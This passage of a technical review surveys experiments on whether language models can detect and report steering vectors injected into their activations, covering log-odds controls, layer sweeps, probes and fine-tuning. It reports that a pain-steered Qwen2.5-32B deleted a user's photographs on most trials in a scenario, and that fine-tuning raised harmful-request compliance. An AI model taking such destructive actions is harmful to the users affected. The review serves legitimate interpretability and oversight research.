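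The obvious questions are weaker controls than they appear. *Introspection or entropy?* points out that when "yes" starts near zero, a large change in the model's underlying scores barely moves its probability. A fairer measure is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

In Vogel's figures, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" on the detection question from 0.76% to 53%, a change of 5.0 in log-odds. On questions whose answer is obviously "no", the probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, a change of about 1.6. For "bread", the changes were 3.5 and 1.1. So the injection also affected unrelated answers, but only roughly a third as much in log-odds.

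Vogel had earlier concluded that the model could detect a vector associated with broadly misaligned behaviour, because "yes" rose from 0.8% to 5.3%. With these controls, the later study found that the vector shifted answers to questions with no settled answer by 16.6 points on average and answers to detection questions by only 2.0, so the team no longer interprets the effect as detection.

### Trained denial or ordinary adjustment

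The signal may weaken because the last layers carry out a denial learned in assistant training. In Gemma3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection of fairly weak injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Trained denial would also explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-32B does well with vaguely worded prompts, which don't lead it to make claims about its internals.

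But trained denial is a poor explanation for the fall in the concept score. Choosing a digit for "music" or "truth" is not a denial, and the calculation excludes the option that would be one. The fall also occurs under the vague and poetic prompts, which should provoke less denial. In Gemma, the features behind the default "No" still work after the refusal direction is removed, so that default is at least partly separate from refusal.

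Alternatively, the last layers may routinely revise answers, especially uncertain ones. Late falls also occur in tasks unrelated to self-report, such as Curth and colleagues' family stories. They aren't universal, since *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) found that later layers of GPT-2 usually raise the probability of the leading word. "Yes" also falls without an injection, which fits a general adjustment and a trained push toward "no" equally well.

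The signal also falls in the late layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the injection, and late layers then suppressed it. On unrelated factual questions, injections mostly favoured "no". This is good evidence that the raised "yes" is specific to the detection question. It doesn't do much to explain why the signal falls, because on the factual questions there was usually no raised "yes" for the last layers to suppress.

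The confusing questions would make a better comparison, but the published layer curves cover only the detection and concept questions. If the "yes" signal for the confusing questions also rose in the upper layers and fell in the last two or three, ordinary adjustment would be the simpler explanation. Running the same experiment on the base model would test the role of assistant training.

The drop in the last layers may not destroy much information. If those layers push every answer toward "no" by the same amount, trials with and without an injection remain just as easy to tell apart. With the explanatory document, they still differ by about 4.4 in log-odds at the output. The lower concept score doesn't prove that information is lost either, because it would also drop if the last layers only spread the probability more evenly over the digits. Calculating an AUROC for the yes–no difference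 at every layer would show whether the signal itself weakens or the model only becomes less likely to say "yes".

For now, a combination seems most likely. Some general adjustment probably causes the late fall, since the fall affects the concept digits as well as "yes". Training, in turn, helps determine how strongly the model favours "no" when asked about its own states.

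## Layer sweeps in small models and the shift toward answering yes

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injecting a concept shifted answers to unrelated questions toward "yes", though usually less than it shifted the answer to the detection question. In some smaller models, the two shifts were about equal. A layer sweep in such a model would peak at the layer where injections disturb the output most, even if the model detected nothing.

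### How a disturbance can look like detection

Just before it answers, a model gives every possible word a raw score called a logit. For a yes-or-no question, the important quantity is the difference

d = logit(yes) − logit(no)

which equals the log-odds of "yes" over "no". According to the objection, an injection makes the model less certain of whatever it was going to answer, which moves d toward zero. Models normally answer "no" when asked whether they detect an injected thought, so any loss of certainty makes "yes" more likely.

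Suppose an injection halves d on every question. With invented starting values, the results would be:

| Question | d before | d after | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | −1 | 12% | 27% |
| Is the Earth round? | +10 | +5 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

On the detection question, d changes the least but the probability changes by far the most. A control that counts "yes" answers to obvious questions, as Lindsey's did, could therefore miss a disturbance that affects every question.

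But halving d never changes its sign, so a loss of certainty alone can't raise the chance of "yes" above 50%. Gemma3-27B reported some concepts on at least 90% of trials, which requires a push toward "yes".

### Fourteen open models

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 post, tested the objection on 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The experiment injected 50 concepts at seven relative depths, from 14% to 100%, and at five strengths. After each injection, the model had to answer "YES" or "NO", either to the detection question or to a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" The post then calculated

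score = change in d on the detection question − change in d on the factual question

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean score was +0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But some individual models had large scores in both directions, including +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 for Llama-3B, −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B.

The average is a poor guide to any particular model, and the interval is too narrow to describe models in general. If the 14 models are the sample, those four scores alone imply an uncertainty of at least about 1 in either direction.

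The post's own explanation implies a weakness in the score. A loss of certainty can make the score positive or negative, depending on which question had the firmer "no" before the injection. In the invented example, d rises by 1 on the detection question and by 5 on the flat-Earth question, so the score is −4. If the starting values were swapped, the score would be +4. Consistent with this, the post found that a question's starting d largely predicted how far an injection moved it.

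The results across layers cast more doubt on the earlier sweeps. The changes on detection and factual questions rose and fell at the same depths, even in models where one change was consistently larger than the other. *Introspection or confusion?*, an earlier post by the physicist Victor Godet, reported the same in Mistral 22B, where a detection question and a control question showed similar patterns across layers and strengths. A peak in "yes" answers at some layer is therefore evidence of detection only if the control answers don't also peak there.

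#### Asking about the wrong concept

The 2026 post also describes a test in which models were asked about a specific concept, such as "oceans", after either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades", was injected. No model moved significantly further toward "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question. The post concludes that the models don't represent what was injected, and that they name the right concept in ordinary trials only because the injected vector is still active and makes the word for that concept more likely.

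This is good evidence that the model doesn't know the content of the change, but weaker evidence that it doesn't detect the change, because a model that noticed a change without knowing what it was would also give the same answer in both cases. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models do notice changes without knowing their content.

#### Reversing the question

Another test changed the detection question to "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and replaced the factual questions with ones whose answer is "yes". A model that detects injections should now move further toward "no" on the detection question than on the factual questions.

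The results were mixed. Qwen-235B moved toward "no" on both the detection question and the factual ones, as a loss of certainty would predict. Mistral-123B moved toward "no" on the detection question but toward "yes" on the factual ones, which fits detection better. Qwen-14B became more likely to say that nothing had been injected. The post suggests that models may also differ in how they interpret the reversed question.

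### A yes-or-no test that fails completely

The clearest case of the problem comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. After the same injections, they also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

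The table shows the average change in d over five strengths.

| Injection layer | Relative depth | Detection question | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | 13% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 25% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 12 | 38% | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| 20 | 63% | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| 30 | 94% | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The two changes had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. Without the control, the model would have seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy at layer 0 and the highest strength, compared with 50% for guessing.

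That accuracy comes from subtracting the model's usual preference for "no" (d = −3.96). The strongest injections at layer 0 raised d by 3.19 on average, so the model still leaned toward "no". From layer 8 upward, the average injection slightly strengthened the preference for "no". A general loss of certainty doesn't explain this strengthening, but the change was again the same for both kinds of question.

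The match is surprisingly exact for questions with such different content, so an independent replication would be useful. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, report the same correlation, but for the same model, layers and strengths. In an appendix, they give identical figures for other settings and conclude that the model's "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to injections. A correlation of 0.999 with the control supports the opposite conclusion, which they draw in the main text.

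### Finding the altered sentence

A general push toward "yes" can't help a model choose among ten sentences, so Hahami and colleagues listed ten sentences and added the vector at one of them. They started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought in "SENTENCE", leaving the model to supply only the number. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for a particular number could not raise the score.

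In a second task, they injected the same concept at different strengths into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again.

| Injection layer | Relative depth | Altered sentence (guessing: 10%) | Stronger injection (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 88% | – |
| 3 | 9% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 | 13% | 65% | – |
| 11–20 | 34–63% | At or below guessing | – |
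| 15–30 | 47–94% | – | 47% |

These results were obtained at favourable injection strengths, but they are far too high to be chance. The model that failed the yes-or-no test has information about the injection's location and strength, and can use it to answer. Godet had been sceptical about introspection but changed his view after a similar localization test worked in small models. He suggests that the models can access the information but are unwilling or unable to say so when asked directly.

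The tasks still don't rule out a version of the original objection. An injection might make a sentence stand out so much that the model would give its number in answer to any question about the list, such as which sentence a teacher chose. Neither paper reports a control that asks such a question. Because the "Yes" was supplied, the model also never had to decide whether anything had happened, unlike in Zou and colleagues' ten-position task, where it could answer "none".

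#### The attention evidence

To see how the information reaches the answer, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 in a version of the task with five sentences. For each attention head, they checked which sentence gained the most attention from the last token of the prompt. In layer 3, this measure identified the altered sentence every time for all 32 heads, compared with 20% expected by chance. Accuracy was 67% to 97% in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% in layers 20 to 31.

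The answer itself took longer to form. The logit lens gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The disturbance in the residual stream shrank from layer to layer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that injections at later layers fail because too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer before it fades.

The number of remaining layers doesn't fully explain the failure. After an injection at layer 2, logit-lens accuracy peaked about 18 layers later. An injection at layer 11 leaves 20 layers, yet the model did no better than guessing. The layers that collect the information may instead sit at a fixed depth, perhaps layers 3 to 8, where the attention signal was strongest. But that signal was measured only after injections at layer 2, so its peak might move with the injection. Repeating the measurement with an injection at layer 6 would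 show whether it does.

### Why the best layers are so much lower than Claude's

Opus 4.1 reported concepts best when Lindsey injected them about two-thirds of the way through its layers, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did best with injections in the lowest eighth. Model size may contribute to this difference, but the tasks also differ in ways that favour different depths.

Lindsey's score required the model to name the concept, and a vector from the lowest layers may represent the concept too poorly for the model to do this. Finding a sentence requires only that its tokens differ from the others.

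The token position of the injection also matters. As in Zou and colleagues' ten-position task, attention has to carry the effect to the last token. In this same Llama model, the head that does most to select the position is in layer 17 and can't read anything added in later layers. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.1 also did best at two-thirds depth when the vector was present only at an earlier sentence, though that task required the model to produce a related word.

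Hahami and colleagues also rescaled every vector to the same length before multiplying it by the strength. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same strength disturbs higher layers less. This makes results from the yes-or-no sweep, which stopped at strength 5, hard to compare across layers. The model still failed the sentence task in the middle layers at strengths up to 20, so rescaling is less likely to explain that failure.

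Results from Gemma3-27B suggest that the best injection layer depends heavily on the experimental set-up, not only on the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found the best layer between 2 and 8 in all five models it tested. In Gemma3-27B, it was layer 8 (13% of the depth) for a choice between "injection" and "no injection", although the search included layers 32 and 40. Other experiments on Gemma3-27B worked best at layer 37 (60%). They took each vector from the end of the prompt instead of from the concept's own word, and scored free replies instead of a numbered choice.

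### Training a model to find the injection

In their fine-tuning study, Hahami, Sinha and Jain ran both bias-free tasks on six models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. With five sentences to choose from, and at each model's best layer and strength, Llama 1B did no better than guessing, Llama 3B reached about 65% accuracy and Llama 8B about 88%. Gemma models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters reached about 85%, 90% and 95% when comparing the strengths of abstract concepts.

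These peaks depend heavily on the settings. Llama 8B found the altered sentence among ten only 16.8% of the time on average across all the layers and strengths tested.

The team then trained the Llama models to give the number of the altered sentence. The table shows the same average for concepts not used in training.

| Model | Before | Trained at layer 3 | Trained at varying layers |
|---|---|---|---|
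| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 28.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 22.7% | 28.3% |

Llama 1B has 16 layers, and the evaluation injected at six of them. The trained model could average 60.6% across those six only if it beat chance at four or more of them, including at least one more than halfway up. Training can therefore teach the model to use injections at depths where it previously could not, so the low band isn't a fixed limit of the transformer, at least in this model.

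Training on random noise vectors raised Llama 1B's score to only 14.9%. The evaluation used concept vectors, so this result shows that learning to find noise transfers poorly to finding concepts. It does not show that the model can't learn to find noise.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the training generalised to comparing injection strengths, where Llama 1B's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the trained model was barely better than chance. The score before training is oddly low, because a model that ignored the injections and always gave one of the two numbers would score 50%. The injections must therefore have been leading it to wrong or unusable answers. The best single setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence that something transferred.

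### Whether noticing an irregularity is introspection

Even a model that passes bias-free tests may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates them by adding a condition that leaves the activations unaltered but includes text such as "You are obsessed with" a given concept in the prompt.

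When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often called these text-only trials injections. Gemma3-27B did so in 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of real injections and 0% of ordinary trials. The wording may partly explain this, since a model that has just read that it is obsessed with olives could reasonably say that someone put olives in its mind.

The team therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

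| What happened | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" | Answered "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Prompt manipulation | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Neither | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The paper treats this as a failure to distinguish the two interventions. That is mostly fair, because the model gave the prompt as the cause more often after an injection than after a real manipulation of the prompt, which it could read. But the answer "injection" was more than twice as common after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so the model's answers carried some information about the cause.

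*Can LLMs Introspect?* also argues that even perfect accuracy here would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule that output "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeded a certain length would be reliable without representing anything about the system's own processing. Better evidence would be an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also uses for other purposes such as hedging its answers, and that experimenters can separate from simple cues like vector length.

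Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a state is reportable when it changes what a model says about itself while the text stays the same, then accurately flagging irregular activations counts as reporting. It could also be useful for monitoring. The text-only trials show that a "yes" may not identify the source of the irregularity, which matters if people want to treat the answer as a report of tampering.

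### How far the objection reaches in larger models

Controls in larger models don't support the idea that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B 20 unrelated questions while injecting concepts. The model normally answered "no" to 18 of them, and for 17 of those, the share of "yes" answers stayed below 3% during injection. The exception was a question about whether it had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time. This may be related to its tendency to guess "apple".

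Injections more easily changed the answers to questions that imitated the detection prompt. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel. It also said, in 16.3% of coherent replies, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the detection rate at every layer where Lederman and Mahowald ran these tests, but they show that an obvious factual question is too easy a control.

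In a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, a member of the *Latent Introspection* team argues that leaving the vector active during the answer adds noise and directly makes the model more likely to say the concept's name. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided both effects by removing the vector before asking the question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could still pick some concepts from a shuffled list, which a general loss of certainty would not explain.

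In an informal test, Hasik found, as the larger studies did, that concept vectors changed the balance between "yes" and "no" more than random vectors of the same length. The size of the disturbance therefore can't be the whole explanation. The change could still come from a disturbance that affects all questions, because later layers may react more strongly to directions that represent concepts.

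In the circuit experiments on Gemma3-27B, no single "yes" direction accounted for detection, which counts against another simple explanation. But there too, an injection works mainly by removing the support for "no". It is still unclear whether it does this for every confident "no" or mainly for those that answer questions about the model's own state.

Failed replications may also depend on which layers were tested. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's strict standard, including in a sweep of layers 70, 90 and 100 (56–79% of the depth). In the same model, Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections at layer 30 (24% of the depth) and a detection rate of only 4.3% at layer 70. A sweep confined to the region that worked for Claude could therefore have missed detections at earlier layers.

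The published control for Claude counted "yes" answers, so it can't rule out a smaller change in d on other questions. A stronger test would measure d at every injection layer, using control questions with the same format and a similar starting value of d. If d still shifted more on the detection question than on the controls at two-thirds of the depth, a general disturbance would not explain the peak.

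## Altered states that probes can read and models do not report

In the smaller models, much of the apparent evidence of detection disappears after controlling for a general bias toward answering "yes". One possible reason for the weak detection is that the alteration fades before the model answers. Ferrara tested this in two studies by altering models' internal states, asking the models about the alterations and training probes on the same activations.

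### Eight models and three controls

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they read questions from standard benchmarks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The alterations included zeroing or rescaling activations, so there was no injected concept for the models to name.

Each altered run had three comparisons. Sham runs left the model unaltered. Other runs added a random vector meant to disturb the next-word probabilities as much as the main alteration did, but the disturbances matched only in Qwen2.5-7B. An unaltered copy of the model received only the visible text, to show how much a reader could infer without access to the altered state.

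Most of the data came from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007 for telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara calculated that the data allowed an advantage over guessing of less than 0.0015.

That bound is less informative than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B nearly always answered that nothing had changed and Mistral nearly always answered that something had. A model that never varies its answer scores exactly 0.5 however many trials it completes, even if the alteration shifts the probabilities behind the answer. The test of all eight models also came out at chance, but it had only 508 usable pairs, with 10 to 94 per model, so it could have missed a modest ability in any one model.

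Ferrara also altered three of the models at six depths between layer 8 and layer 31, targeting attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features as well as the residual stream. The AUROC was 0.504 over 1,113 pairs, and the conclusion was the same at every depth. When asked which layer had changed, the models said they could not tell in 967 of 1,184 altered trials.

GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of runs with a random vector, but on only 7% of runs with the main alteration and 5% of sham runs. Its answers therefore seem to respond to some disturbances, but not to the ones Ferrara was mainly testing.

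### The probe and the confidence rating

Linear probes easily decoded the main alteration. At layer 16, where Ferrara made it, a probe told altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. At layers 20 and 24, the probes made no errors on 48 held-out recordings from each model, and the same was true at Mistral's last layer, layer 31. Zero errors in 48 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

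So the alteration had not faded. But these probes used an average over all the prompt's tokens, so they don't show that the information had reached the last token, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings contained some information about whether its internal state had been altered. In the eight-model test, the model said that nothing had changed on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with a usable answer. Its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials, and the rating distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647.

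That makes the rating a weak report of the altered state, but it may not be specific to the question. An alteration that made the model less certain of everything would also lower the rating, and Ferrara doesn't compare it with the model's confidence in answers to unrelated questions. This was also the strongest result among eight models, and Ferrara doesn't correct for having looked at all eight.

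### Injected pain, joy and ocean

The models in that study may have had no words for a zeroed activation. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, therefore injected states that have names. The main one was a "pain" direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had derived by comparing activations on descriptions of pain with those on matched descriptions of other states. Others represented emotions, such as sadness and joy, or neutral topics, such as the ocean and bread.

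The experimenter added a vector while the model read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, with the vector switched off, the model had to say what had changed by choosing pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. Because the vector also changed the written answer, the model might infer the state from its own words. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same text without the vector, and compared the responses to see what the state added beyond the text.

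Injecting a pain state made the models almost no more likely to name pain. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and injection strength, each with 120 trials, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B never named it. In the remaining combination, Llama named it four times with the state injected and three times from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B did not name it in any of 2,880 trials.

The models mostly answered that nothing had changed, so a poor label can't explain the result. The label "pain" may still not fit the state well. When Ferrara asked Llama to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" and none for physical pain.

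Trained denial doesn't fully explain the failure to report either. One version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to stop denying that it has feelings. Under one wording, it reported a pattern with no emotional character on 90% to 96% of trials, including those with no injection, and never named pain.

This time the probes read the last token before the answer. They distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the model had only the altered text. Under the layer rule, a state injected at layer 16 can reach the last token only from layer 17 upward. Consistent with this, a probe for seven conditions in Llama scored 37% to 46% up to layer 16, about 99% at layer 17 and 99.5% in the last layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last-layer score was 84%.

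Llama therefore had the information at the right token with 14 layers remaining, so a shortage of layers does not explain well why it failed to report the state. Yet pain left the log-probability of the "pain" option almost unchanged at the output (−0.01), while joy and ocean raised those of their own options by 1.06 and 2.22. Some of those increases came from the altered text.

The pain direction affected what models chose to do, although they did not report the state that probes could decode. In a text scenario, Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that deleted a user's photographs or one that turned on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without an injection, but did so on 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with sadness and 23% with a random vector.

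Injecting some other states slightly raised the score of the matching answer option. At the highest strength, injecting calm into Qwen2.5-7B raised the score of the "calm" option more than that of any of the other ten on 55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. These shifts rarely made the correct option the model's top answer, and Ferrara found no such pattern for pain or sadness.

Keeping the vector active during the question made little difference at the strength used in the original pain research, where models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself. It named pain equally often when judging a neutral passage that the prompt attributed to someone else, so the vector was affecting its judgment in general. Fear was an exception in Qwen2.5-7B, which named it in 37% of reports about itself and 8% of judgments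 of the passage.

### Injection at early, middle and late layers

Ferrara repeated the test at other depths in the two smaller models. The models chose from the full list of options and also between pairs of labels, such as sadness and fear, where they could not answer "nothing".

| Injection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Effect on choices between two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Layer 8 (25%) | Layer 8 (29%) | Moved toward the injected state for sadness, joy and ocean, but not pain |
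| Middle | Layer 16 (50%) | Layer 16 (57%) | Occasionally moved toward states such as joy, never toward pain or sadness |
| Late | Layer 24 (75%) | Layer 22 (79%) | No significant change |

When sadness was injected at layer 8, for example, Llama chose sadness over fear 18 percentage points more often than it did from the text alone. With the full list, the injected state was the top answer on at most 3 of 60 trials at the early and late layers.

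Ferrara suggests that a vector from layer 8 may still carry the word it was built from. The exceptions also fit the earlier finding that small models use injections most in their lowest layers. Ferrara ran the main tests at layer 16, which is in the range where Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could not locate an altered sentence. The only test below layer 8 was at layer 4, where Ferrara added the vector only at the last token before the answer. The models did not name pain more often than chance there either.

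### Training models to report injections

Both studies also trained a model to report the altered state it had previously failed to report. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B learned from 400 random directions and then detected all 100 new ones, with no false positives in 100 sham trials. In the pain study, Ferrara kept the text identical across conditions, so the models could identify the condition only from their internal state. The trained models reported the right condition on all 40 new tasks.

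In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. They injected each concept at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
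| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false positive in this test, but Gemma's false-positive rate was 4% to 6% in a separate test of token positions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

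The team also trained and tested two models at other depths. Gemma detected 95% to 100% of injections at 50%, 67% and 83% of its depth. When the injection depth was 25%, it reported an injection on every trial, including those without one. Llama 3 8B did best at 67%. These depths are much deeper in the network than those at which untrained small models locate an altered word or sentence. The trained models also had to name the injected concept, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that early layers have not yet formed its meaning.

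Gemma's results also give some evidence of how many layers a report needs. The model has 42 layers, so an injection at 83% depth (layer 35) leaves six above it, and these were enough for the trained model to report the injection. After an injection at layer 28, the logit lens showed a detection signal by layer 34, also six layers later. In Gemma3-27B, a larger model not trained to report injections, the most important component was eight layers above the injection.

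Training had harmful side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. The trained models were also easier to steer toward wrong answers, so detecting an injection did not help them resist it. But when Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 1B to locate injections, its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 49.1% to 46.7%.

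### What a trained reporter shows about an untrained one

If a model can be trained to report an altered state, its activations contain enough information for a report and the test can detect one. The model may still have lacked this ability before training, because training changes the weights and may create the link between the state and the model's output.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that training mostly redirects an existing computation. In trained Gemma, the layers above the injection turn different concept vectors toward a shared direction. One linear formula, fitted on other concepts, predicts the resulting change in the last layer well. Adding the predicted change to that layer gave nearly the same probability of a detection report as an ordinary injection (0.503 and 0.502), while adding the raw concept vector there gave 0.326.

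A similar formula works for the untrained model, but the change it predicts doesn't trigger detection in the trained one. This is only modest evidence for an existing path, because a linear formula might predict how disturbances of many kinds spread through the upper layers, whether or not the model could report them.

If training gave models a general ability to put their internal states into words, it should also help them name states outside the training set. In the pain study, Ferrara trained models on six directions and tested them on five others. With the wording used in training, Llama never named the new states correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at most 6% of the time. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. But the training never rewarded the labels for the new states, and may have taught the models to avoid them. When Ferrara asked Qwen how it felt, a question not used in training,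 it correctly named anger, one of the new states, on 51% of trials.

Transfer to new concepts was much better with 500 training concepts, but it still depended on the method used to make the vectors. Gemma detected 91% of vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training (a cosine similarity of 0.86), but only 1% of vectors from a method that gave a cosine similarity of 0.29. The models had learned to detect a family of similar directions rather than disturbances in general.

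Training on naturally occurring states has a further problem, because many internal features rise and fall together. A model trained to report one may learn to read another. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this by replacing the target value with a random one during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement:

loss = average error between the model's report, given do(a = v), and v

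Here a is the internal value and "do" means the experimenter sets it to v. Other features then no longer predict the answer, unless the change affects them. Adding this loss to ordinary training helped most on new inputs where the usual correlations were weak. Ferrara's trained reporters passed a similar test, in which the experimenter set the state and kept the text fixed.

The smaller the change that gets a model to report an injection, the stronger the evidence that the model already had the ability. Adding an explanatory document to the prompt, which changes no weights, made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B far more likely to report an injection. Training a single vector greatly increased detection in Gemma3-27B. Fonseca Rivera and Africa retrained many attention and MLP weights, which could much more easily have created a new ability.

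### Why other studies found reports

The experiments that found reports differ from Ferrara's in several ways at once.

| Difference | Studies that found reports | Ferrara's two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Claude models, and open models from 2 to 405 billion parameters | 0.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| State | Concept vectors, sometimes only those that worked best | Zeroed or rescaled activations, or vectors for emotions and topics |
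| Layer and strength | Often the best of many combinations | Mostly one middle layer, at several strengths |
| Prompt | Often explained the injection, or said that one had happened | Usually asked for a fixed format and offered "nothing changed" |
| Scoring | Free replies, probabilities or a position in a list | Mostly the chosen answer, compared with sham runs or the text alone |

Model size can't be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues got untrained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to locate injected concepts well above chance. In the pain study, the larger Qwen2.5-32B said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from the same family and of the same size, showed signs of detection, but it too would have said "no" almost every time without the explanatory document.

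Weak injections are unlikely to explain the pain results, since the injections changed the written answer on at least 79% of tasks. The choice of state matters more for the first study. Zou and colleagues' models did not report random vectors, so a meaningless alteration may be a poor test of whether a model can report a concept.

A change in the prompt or scoring alone can change a result. In Zou and colleagues' task, Llama-3.1-8B located 72% of injections when the ten positions were labeled with digits in order, but 27% when they were labeled with number words in random order. With shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

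The small-model successes also mostly involve saying where a change occurred, whereas Ferrara's models had to say whether something had changed, or name it. An experiment could connect the two sets of results by injecting the pain direction at one of ten words in Llama-3.1-8B, in layers 0 to 4, and asking the model for both the position of the injection and the name of the state. If the model found the position but could not name the state, its failure to report pain in the pain study would be due to the question and the injection layer as well as a missing path to the word "pain".

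## The middle layers whose contents Claude can put into words

Probes could decode states in Ferrara's models that the models did not report. The Jacobian lens starts instead from what a model might say, by looking for directions in its activations that make particular words more likely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that these directions carry meaningful content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. They then tested whether the model's answers about its own state depend on that content.

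### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to the residual stream at one token changes the final layer's vector at that token and at every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes the relationship. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Within each text, they averaged over every token t where the change could occur and every token t′, at or after t, where it could have an effect:

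Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The lens then uses Jₗ in place of all the layers above l:

J-lens at layer l = softmax(U · norm(Jₗ·hₗ))

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the vector unchanged.

Averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on the text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the activations for "spider" push the model toward "8". Across a thousand varied texts, the same activations would mostly push it toward "spider". The average therefore keeps the words that a state generally disposes the model to say and removes most of the effects specific to one question. It also includes effects on later tokens, so a word can rank high in the lens without being a likely next word.

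The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last few layers. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the J-lens recovers intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly misses. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens predicts the next word poorly. Through most of the model, it is even less accurate than the logit lens.

In one example, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. They applied the lens partway through the copied word "crookedly". From lower to higher layers, the lens returned "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it returned "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing.

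### The J-space

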